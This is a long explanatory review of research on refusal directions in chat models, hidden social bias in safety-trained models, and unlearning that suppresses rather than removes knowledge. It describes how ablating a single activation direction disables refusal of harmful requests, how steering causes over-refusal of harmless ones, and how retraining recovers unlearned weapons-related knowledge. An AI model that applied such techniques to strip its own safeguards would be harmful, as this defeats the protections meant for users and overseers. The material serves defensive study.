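If safety training leaves most of a model's abilities in place, something must still determine when the model uses them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely governs whether it refuses. In each of 13 open models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, removing the direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga might be dangerous.

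Removing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. The largest Llama 3 model's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a test of general knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where scores fell consistently (from 61.8% to 59.5% for the same model). Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so good answers often resemble refusals.

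They describe the result as an existence proof and say it may not hold for larger or proprietary models. The result seems to extend beyond the transformer, the standard design for language models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined Falcon-Mamba, which lacks the attention mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different words. A single rotation of the activation space turned a transformer's refusal direction into one that controlled refusal in Falcon-Mamba.

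### The kinship with debiasing

The refusal direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the gender direction in a similar way, from the differences between paired words such as *she* and *he*. The method in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* is even more similar because it subtracts the average vector of one gender group from that of the other. All three methods treat a difference between groups as the direction of a concept, and a vector's projection onto that direction as the amount of the concept present.

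A difference between averages includes everything that distinguishes the two groups. *She* and *he* differ in little besides gender, but harmful and harmless requests differ in at least two ways, their harmfulness and whether the model refuses them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, brought concept-erasure research to bear on refusal directly. (Belrose had also led the work on LEACE.) They pointed out that projecting a direction out sets the amount of a concept to zero, but zero doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is absent. Suppose the component along some direction averages 5 in texts without a concept and 9 in texts with it. Setting it to zero then produces activations unlike those of either group. Their method, affine concept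 editing, measures the concept from a reference point instead:

$$\vec{v}\,'=\vec{v}-\text{proj}_r(\vec{v})+\text{proj}_r(\mu_0)+\alpha r,\qquad r=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the average activation without the concept, $\mu_1$ is the average activation with it, and $\text{proj}_r$ is the part of a vector that lies along $r$. In the example, $\alpha=0$ sets the component to 5 and $\alpha=1$ sets it to 9, whatever it was before.

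Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten models. Whether Llama 3 8B refused depended mostly on $\alpha$ and very little on the request. A recurrent network produced nonsense after plain projection but coherent text after affine editing. In preliminary tests, LEACE did no better and often did worse, so its stronger guarantee against linear classifiers did not improve control over behaviour.

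### The roles are reversed

The geometry is similar, but the direction plays opposite roles in the two cases.

| | Gender in word vectors | Refusal in chat models |
|---|---|---|
| What the direction carries | Part of the unwanted bias | Much of the safety fix |
| What lies elsewhere | The rest of the bias | The ability to give harmful answers |
| Effect of removing the direction | The bias passes the usual test but survives | The fix fails and the ability survives |

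Hard debiasing leaves much of the bias in place because the bias is spread more widely than the part it removes. Refusal training is fragile because its effect is concentrated in one direction, while the ability it restrains is spread more widely. Refusal would probably be harder to remove if it were spread as widely as gender bias is.

The scores on general tests are only indirect evidence that the dangerous ability is separate from the refusal direction, since those tests don't measure dangerous knowledge. Better evidence is that the altered models gave unsafe answers without being trained on examples of them, so they must already have been able to produce such answers.

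In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied when a model acquires its refusal direction and its understanding of morality. The study mainly used OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from many stages of training. The directions that represented moral content formed during pretraining, and fine-tuning then rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model, which suggests that later training mostly created it. Removing the refusal direction changed the model's score on moral judgements by only 0.02.

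In Llama 3.1, by contrast, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The fix is therefore not always separate from the model's understanding. Researchers also disagree about how much of refusal comes from safety training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which pretrained models already refused many requests, so safety training may amplify an existing mechanism.

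### One direction or many?

Researchers had already debated how many directions represent gender. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) compared the differences between male and female words with those between random words, and concluded that there was roughly one important gender direction. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) named and tested the assumption behind hard debiasing, that gender bias lies in a linear subspace. Among erasure methods, *Null It Out* removed many directions, while *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* needed to remove only one to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender. But a nonlinear classifier still predicted gender with 81.6% accuracy after one direction was removed and 85.0% after many were.

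The number of gender directions to remove therefore depended on the kind of classifier that had to fail. The argument about refusal is mainly about control, meaning how many directions someone must change to alter the model's behaviour. Changing one direction can be enough to control a behaviour even if many others also contain information about it.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the single-direction account. Instead of subtracting averages, they trained directions to have the desired effects on refusal while changing other behaviour as little as possible. This reduced the loss on TruthfulQA by about 40% on average, so part of that loss came from an imprecise direction. They also found whole families of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with perpendicular basis vectors $b_1,\dots,b_k$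 contains every direction of the form

$$\lambda_1b_1+\lambda_2b_2+\dots+\lambda_kb_k,\qquad\lambda_i\ge0$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are not all zero. Each direction in the cone should control refusal by itself. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

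Removing one direction can weaken another in later layers even when the two are perpendicular, so perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other in this way. They found several, and removing more of them had a larger effect, though each additional one added less. But they trained all the directions towards the same example replies, which they acknowledge may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

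More directions would make refusal more robust only if they acted as backups for one another, so that an attacker had to defeat them all. If refusal needs every direction to work, each one is another point of failure. This is the case for the cones, since changing a single direction from the cone is enough to defeat refusal. The independent directions are partly backups, because each had a weaker effect alone than several had together.

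Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) reconciled some of these results in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* by looking for the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control. In both of the small models they tested, one direction was enough for refusals caused by safety training, and any of several directions could work. When they instead instructed a model to refuse everything, including questions about nuclear fusion, even five directions did not give reliable control. Removing the directions had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B and made Qwen 2.5 3B incoherent.

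This suggests that refusal depends on a single direction because of how safety training produces it, not because refusing inherently works that way. The evidence is limited, since a small set of directions might still work even though three methods failed to find one.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its own tendency to refuse. The two usually go together, so they examined harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that models refused. Activations at the end of the user's request clustered by harmfulness, while those just before the reply clustered by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

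Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They asked models whether a request, such as one for help making a cake, could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

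The first result is more informative because a direction that merely triggered refusals would have favoured "No", so the harmfulness direction must do something else. The second result doesn't establish that the model's judgement stayed the same, because the refusal direction favours "No" whatever the model's judgement. When the request was for a bomb, adding that direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". In the comments on an online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't really refusing. The researchers replied that the direction mostly elicits the words models use to refuse, which is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens.

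Later evidence for the harmfulness direction is mixed. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding it reversed 33% of the answers to such questions in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. An apparent effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a stricter comparison with random directions.

If the signals are separate, a model can stop refusing while still representing a request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found this with some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. Refusal is fragile on this account, but a developer can use the harmfulness signal as a second safeguard. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that reached 75% accuracy on persuasive jailbreak prompts for the Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

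### Eleven categories of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons other than danger. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

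But adding any one of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones, compared with 50% of each in the test set before the change. The style of refusal differed. One direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

Joad and colleagues explained this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. The categories shared a core set of refusal features, and each had some of its own. Removing a direction computed from safety refusals left about 30% to 50% of refusals intact in the categories unrelated to safety. Directions computed from a single category generally transferred poorly to the others, while one computed from a mixture of all categories suppressed refusals broadly.

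The variety therefore offers only limited protection, because the shared core remains a common point of failure. The refusals that remained after removal of the safety direction mostly concerned missing information or things the model couldn't do, so they do little to keep dangerous answers from users. Joad and colleagues studied only three models, with about seven to nine billion parameters, and larger models may have more redundancy.

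### Making refusal less fragile

These findings suggest different remedies. If refusal depends mostly on one direction, developers could try to spread the mechanism out so that no small change disables it. If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, they could try to connect them more closely. *HARC* (2026) takes the second approach by fine-tuning the model to couple the two directions, both while it reads a request and while it replies. The paper reports better safety without a loss of general abilities.

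Reblitz-Richardson reports that in OLMo-3, refusal responded mainly to a narrow harm signal, while the model's moral judgements drew on a much wider range of moral content. This comparison used only 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for the overall difference included zero. In Llama 3.1, refusal drew on about as wide a range of moral content as judgement did. Training refusal to depend on more of what a model has learned might make it harder to remove without damaging the model, but Reblitz-Richardson leaves this as an open question.

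Changing a direction requires access to a model's internals, so this weakness mainly affects models whose weights are public. Making refusal more distributed in those models would make it harder to remove, but they would still have the ability to give harmful answers.

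## Social bias that remains in safety-trained chat models

Safety training teaches chat models to avoid expressing social stereotypes as well as to decline dangerous requests. Gonen and Goldberg's question about word vectors also applies to these models, because a model that rejects a stereotype when asked about it may still rely on it in other tasks. Several studies have found this pattern, but they suggest seemingly opposite remedies. One team reduced bias by making a model more aware of race, and another by removing information about race from a model's activations.

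Researchers can test a model for a stereotype explicitly, by asking about it openly, or implicitly, by giving the model an indirect task that could reveal it. In an explicit test, they might ask how strongly the model agrees that *black* is related to *revolver* and *white* to *wallet*. In an implicit test, they might give it the words *revolver* and *wallet* and ask it to write either *black* or *white* after each. Both examples follow prompts from *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025).

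*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) divides implicit tests into word association, text generation and decision-making. The terms "explicit" and "implicit" come from psychology, but here they describe kinds of test and don't imply that a model has conscious or unconscious attitudes.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether language models judge people by how they write. They paired tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", with versions in standard American English ("I am so happy..."). They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives like *intelligent* and *lazy*. No prompt mentioned race. They tested 12 versions of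 five models, the newest of which was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In a series of studies that began in 1933, psychologists asked Americans to choose adjectives that described African Americans. The models' associations with the dialect were closest to the 1933 answers, but even more negative. When the researchers asked the same models directly about African Americans, the associations were much more positive.

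The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. Tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text suggested that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the stereotypes.

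Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of training with human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans or their dialect.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
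| Asked about African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Shown African American English | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

The average favourability of the openly expressed adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The average for the dialect did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03).

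Hofmann and colleagues concluded that human feedback hides racism without removing it. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the training may have corrected open racism but never affected dialect prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues describe dialect prejudice as a fundamentally different kind of bias from open racism, and they note that common datasets for this training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. They also compared two commercial models that may differ in more than human feedback, and their statistical test used only nine prompts for each model.

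### Passing explicit tests and failing implicit ones

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with GPT-4, which showed little bias on three standard tests. In one of them, when a question about two people did not contain enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it couldn't tell.

They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had earlier adapted for word vectors. This version needs only a prompt, so it works on commercial models whose activations are not public. The prompt lists words and asks the model to write one of two group labels after each. Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the labels, such as *girl* and *boy*, and let $X_a$ and $X_b$ be the words that stereotypes associate with each group, such as arts subjects and sciences. If $N(s,X)$ is the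 number of words from $X$ that the model pairs with $s$, the score is

$$\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1$$

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 assigned *girl* to five arts subjects and two sciences, and *boy* to five sciences and two arts subjects, which gives a score of 0.43. In another, it wrote *white* after all eight pleasant words and *black* after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

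Bai and colleagues tested eight safety-trained models on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19. The exceptions were negative associations with Asian and Hispanic names. Larger models tended to be more biased on this test. No model refused the test, but the models refused about 20% of a second set of prompts, which asked for decisions. One of these prompts described a married couple, Julia and Ben, and asked who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, although earlier research found that GPT-4 largely rejected openly sexist statements.

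The decisions were less biased than the word associations, but the two were related. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports that a one-point increase in GPT-4's association score, the distance from no bias to the maximum, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. The researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, so GPT-4's word choices might have influenced the decision that followed. The relationship may therefore be weaker when a model decides without first completing a word association test.

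Bai and colleagues say they don't necessarily want a model with no implicit bias, because it might be unable to recognise stereotypes. A score of zero is therefore not obviously the right goal. Word vectors have a similar problem, since nobody knows what score a fair embedding should get. The study also couldn't show the effect of safety training, because it included no models from before that training.

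### The same model before and after alignment

Sun and colleagues, including Hofmann and Bai, made that comparison with Llama 3 70B, whose base and aligned versions differ only in their training after pretraining. They wrote 9,232 prompts about three stereotypes that link Black people with negative qualities, guilt and weapons. The explicit and implicit prompts matched closely in length, wording and content.

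For explicit prompts, the score is the percentage of answers that agree with the stereotype, and the ideal is zero. For implicit prompts, it is the percentage of answers that pair *black* with the negative word, and 50% is neutral.

| Llama 3 70B | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment therefore greatly reduced explicit bias and increased implicit bias. This goes further than the earlier studies, in which a bias merely survived.

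Two variations suggested that the aligned model was treating *black* and *white* as colours even without being told to. When Sun and colleagues replaced the words with names such as *DeShawn* and *Jake*, the model's implicit bias fell to 38.5%, a slight lean in the opposite direction. When they told the model to consider black and white purely as colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction.

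To check this, they looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the activations for *black* and *white* from the implicit prompts into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how much this changed the probability of each answer:

$$r_{\text{blind}}=\Delta P_{\text{colour}}-\Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means the copied activations favoured colour. The aligned model scored 0.188 on the implicit prompts, 0.189 when told to think of colours, and −0.345 with names. The base model scored −0.022 on the implicit prompts, so it represented both meanings about equally.

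Sun and colleagues concluded that alignment trains a model to avoid biased responses when it detects that race is involved, but also makes it less likely to detect race in an ambiguous prompt. When it doesn't detect race, its guardrails aren't triggered. The researchers compare this to people who try to be fair by not noticing race and so overlook discrimination.

### Making a model more aware of race

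If this account is right, making a model represent race should reduce its bias. Sun and colleagues tested this on the aligned 8B model. They recorded its activations for *black* and *white* in the phrase "Race: black and white", then used them to replace the usual activations in the implicit prompts. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, closing about 55% of the gap to the neutral level of 50%. The replacement worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18.

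They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which the answers treated *black* and *white* as racial terms. Fine-tuning only the early layers reduced implicit bias to 42.3%, compared with 58.7% for the late layers. Explicit bias fell from 61.1% to 11.5% with early layers and to 0.5% with all layers. But after fine-tuning all layers, the model failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, up from 0.7%, so the 0.5% figure partly reflects a less useful model.

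These experiments support the claim that awareness of race can reduce bias, but they have three weaknesses. First, inserting unusual activations might push answers towards 50% just by disrupting the task. Disruption is a less likely explanation for the fine-tuning result, because the model began to mention racial perspectives in its answers. Second, many of the training answers described racial inequality, so the model may have learned to watch for discrimination as well as to read *black* as a racial term. Third, the 8B model still had an explicit bias of 61.1%. Its guardrails were not working well even when race was obvious, so it is a poor stand-in for the 70B model whose behaviour the experiments were meant to explain.

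The study's choice of words is a more basic limitation. *Black* and *white* are also colours, and English uses them to mean bad and good in phrases that have nothing to do with people. If a model is told to think only of colours and pairs *black* with *tragic*, the pairing is not clearly about Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This is a reasonable way to judge whether an association could offend, but it makes the 91.4% figure weak evidence of racial prejudice.

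Part of the increase may also come from better instruction-following. Base models often answer questions inconsistently, which would pull their scores towards 50% on both tests, and the base model tested here had an explicit score of 49.6%. An aligned model that applied the same colour associations more consistently would get a higher implicit score without being more prejudiced.

Tests of newer models provide some independent support for the role of awareness. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' word association test to models with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before answering. They used the 15 stereotypes on which the original study found consistent bias.

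| Average bias score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, a widely recognised stereotype. It had almost no effect on skin-tone words, perhaps because *dark* and *light* have so many meanings unrelated to people. It also didn't reduce associations that involve no social group, such as the negative associations of the word *cause*, which often appears next to words like *damage*. This pattern would make sense if reasoning gives a model more opportunity to detect and avoid stereotypes. But Apsel and Jones measured only the models' answers, and two of the four comparisons showed no significant change. Of the two reductions, the Claude result is better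 evidence for an effect of reasoning because it compares one model with reasoning on and off, whereas the OpenAI result compares two different models.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview a job candidate, using résumés that were identical except for signs of race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, this instruction was enough to keep bias close to zero.

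The bias returned when the researchers added realistic details: a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. The difference for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Every model tested favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men whenever a bias appeared. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's company description made little difference.

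Reasoning eliminated the racial bias that Meta's description had caused in three commercial models, but the bias returned when the prompt also demanded high selectivity. The researchers then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and found no mention of race or gender in its written reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models, using the affine concept editing that Marshall and colleagues had developed for refusal. At every layer and every word, they set the activation's value along the race and gender directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, so that every candidate had the same neutral values. Setting the values to zero instead made the Gemma 3 models unable to produce valid answers, which fits Marshall and colleagues' warning that a value of zero doesn't necessarily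 mean a concept is absent.

The edit kept bias below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest loss in Gemma 3 12B. The edit worked on résumés even though its directions came from a separate set of artificial scenarios that did not resemble them. Karvonen and Marks contrast this result with earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but found that their edit transferred poorly between prompt templates.

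This success is surprising because hard debiasing also removed a single direction and failed. But the résumé test is easier to pass in one respect, because paired résumés differ only in the cue the researchers changed. The test therefore can't detect bias that arises from other differences between real applicants. Gonen and Goldberg's example of a résumé screener involved such differences, including words that men use more often.

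Karvonen and Marks tested one indirect cue by removing names and adding membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly White university, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models again favoured candidates associated with Black colleges, and the same edit largely removed the difference. This is encouraging, but real résumés contain many weaker cues that the experiment didn't cover.

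### Two remedies for different tasks

The results can both hold if awareness of race has different effects in different tasks. In the hiring test, the two candidates differ only in race, so a model that can't use race has no other reason to treat them differently. In the word association test, the model must assign *black* to something, and the word keeps the colour's negative associations even without its racial meaning. Removing race from that task would remove a reason for caution but leave those associations.

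Each remedy would probably fail on the other task, though neither team tried the other's method. Sun and colleagues' aligned model barely represented race in the ambiguous prompts, so erasing race there should change little. Making a hiring model more aware of race could widen the gap between candidates.

Sun and colleagues found an anti-Black bias with the ambiguous words but a slight pro-Black bias with names. The result with names is consistent with Karvonen and Marks's finding that models favoured Black candidates when names revealed race. In both studies, safety-trained models may have overcorrected once race was clear.

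A model that is aware of race can still be biased, however. In one of Bai and colleagues' decision tests, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It was more likely to give the secretarial job to the Black candidate, even though the prompt had stated both candidates' race. This result may differ from Karvonen and Marks's because GPT-4 had to rank one person above the other. Bai and colleagues found less bias when they asked for a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time. Awareness of race seems to help only when a model has also learned to avoid the stereotype in that kind of task.

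Neither remedy removes the stereotype. Sun and colleagues' method relies on the model to recognise an association and then suppress it. Karvonen and Marks say that they aimed to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, and that a model might still associate nurses with caregiving. An employer may care only about equal treatment of candidates, which it can measure directly.

### What a 2026 audit found about refusals

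In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias, including caste, religion and nationality. They concluded that models resist stereotypes on explicit tasks but reproduce them on implicit ones. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, so they have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. The contrast between explicit and implicit tests may not hold for newer models.

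Their own figures don't support this as a general rule. They scored each model by the proportion of its answers that matched a stereotype, excluding refusals and irrelevant replies, so 0.5 is neutral. The average score was 0.980 on explicit decision prompts, such as asking which of two people should eat with the village elders, and 0.815 on sentence completion, an implicit task. When the models answered, they therefore gave stereotyped answers more often on the explicit task. Across all tasks, four of the seven models had a higher average on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones.

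The scores depended much more on the particular task than on whether it was explicit or implicit.

| Task | Type | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a person for a role or resource | Explicit | 0.910 | 1.000 |
| Judging which sentence is more plausible | Explicit | 0.156 | 0.818 |
| Completing a sentence | Implicit | 0.574 | 0.994 |
| Filling in a blank | Implicit | 0.989 | 0.996 |
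| Choosing how a story continues | Implicit | 0.146 | 0.384 |
| Assigning two people to roles | Implicit | 0.070 | 0.984 |

Some of the prompts also invite stereotypes. The decision prompts ask for a one-word choice, which leaves no room to say that the groups deserve equal treatment. The role-assignment prompts tell the model to answer according to "common societal perceptions", so a stereotyped answer may accurately describe those perceptions. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether a model only knows a stereotype or also tends to act on it.

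The audit provides better evidence that refusals can hide bias. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the decision prompts, but every answer it gave matched the stereotype. It refused only 1.6% of the sentence-completion prompts and scored 0.574 on them, close to neutral. Measuring bias as the share of all prompts that got a stereotyped answer would treat refusals as unbiased answers, and so understate the bias in the decisions the model did make.

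In the fill-in-the-blank task, the models refused more often when the description was negative than when it was positive. The refusal rates were 13.6% and 3.4% for prompts about race, and 8.7% and 1.0% for prompts about caste. A model might therefore decline to say which caste is polluted but answer that Brahmins are pure, which expresses the same hierarchy. When the models did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotyped option for both kinds of description.

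Even the evidence on refusals is incomplete, because each model answered only 136 to 1,361 of the 2,478 decision prompts, or about 28% on average across the seven models. The average refusal rate was only 16.1%, so most of the missing answers were not refusals. The scoring method also excludes irrelevant replies and replies that repeat the prompt, but the audit doesn't explain why there would be so many. The 0.980 therefore describes a minority of the prompts, and the models might have behaved differently on the rest.

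## Unlearning that hides knowledge and attempts to delete it

Training a model to refuse leaves most of its knowledge in place, so anyone who disables the refusal can get at that knowledge. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model would have nothing dangerous to reveal even if it answered every request. Developers also have legal reasons to want unlearning. Ren and colleagues point to European data-protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, and a language model may have learned such data from its training text.

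A developer could delete the unwanted documents and pretrain the model again, but that is usually too expensive, so most unlearning methods briefly fine-tune the finished model instead. In tests since 2024, these methods have mostly hidden knowledge, while changes to pretraining have come much closer to keeping it out.

### How the main methods work

An unlearning method usually starts from a forget set, which is text containing the target knowledge, and a retain set, which is text representing what the model should still be able to do. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so each step makes that text less probable. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. It minimises

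$$-L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where each $L$ is the model's error in predicting the text and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. The first term has no lower limit, because a text can always become less probable. Training can therefore keep pushing until it ruins the model.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, avoids this by using half of DPO, the preference-training method. It keeps the part of the loss that concerns the rejected reply and drops the part that concerns the preferred one. Let $r$ be the ratio of a text's probability under the new model to its probability under the original. The loss is then

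$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^\beta)\big]$$

where the average runs over the forget set and $\beta$ is a positive constant, as in DPO. Differentiating the loss shows that each step pushes down the log-probability of the text with a strength of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r$ is 1 and the strength is 1, the same as for gradient ascent. As the text becomes less probable, $r$ approaches zero and the push fades away.

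Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a model's activations instead of its outputs. Training moves the activations at certain layers towards a random vector when the model processes text on the target topic, and keeps them close to the original model's activations for other text. The later layers then receive scrambled input whenever the topic comes up.

Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as methods meant to remove knowledge and RMU as one meant to suppress it, but they argue that gradient ascent also suppresses knowledge. Its objective rewards errors only when the forget text is in the prompt, so a model can satisfy it by learning to recognise the topic and answer badly.

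They cite an experiment that supports this explanation by comparing a model's activations for facts it had unlearned, facts it had kept, and similar facts it had never seen. The activations for kept and never-seen facts stayed close together, but those for unlearned facts formed a separate cluster. If the model had forgotten the unlearned facts, their activations should have looked like those for the never-seen facts. Another study found that unlearned models failed to answer an ordinary question when it appeared beside a question about the forgotten material.

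### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A relearning test can be hard to interpret, because retraining a model on the missing knowledge may simply teach it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that rules this out.

They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model trained on the resulting text would have slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the date only if the weights afterwards give no clue as to which year was correct. In symbols,

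$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the original model's weights and $U$ is the unlearning method. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the new weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by trying to recover the unlearned facts. They collected facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They made the model unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth.

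The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. Besides the historical dates, the researchers used general exam questions and questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which covers knowledge related to dangerous weapons. They removed WMDP questions that relied on the same information, and split the exam questions by subject so that the groups had little in common. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining, and limited the loss of accuracy on other material to 5%.

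They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

on the held-out facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

Knowing the dates of some events doesn't help with the dates of unrelated ones, so the retraining could not have taught the model the held-out facts, which must still have been in its weights. Unlearning had suppressed all five groups of facts in the same way, and reversing the suppression for four groups also reversed it for the fifth.

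Two checks support this interpretation. In the first, Deeb and Roger assigned random birth years to invented names. They took a model that had never seen these birth years, retrained it on four groups of them, and tested it on the fifth. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, which shows that retraining adds little by itself.

For the second check, they built a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate, then ran the unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge.

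Even when the researchers increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining recovered much of the forgotten knowledge. The need to preserve the model's other abilities therefore doesn't fully explain why the methods failed.

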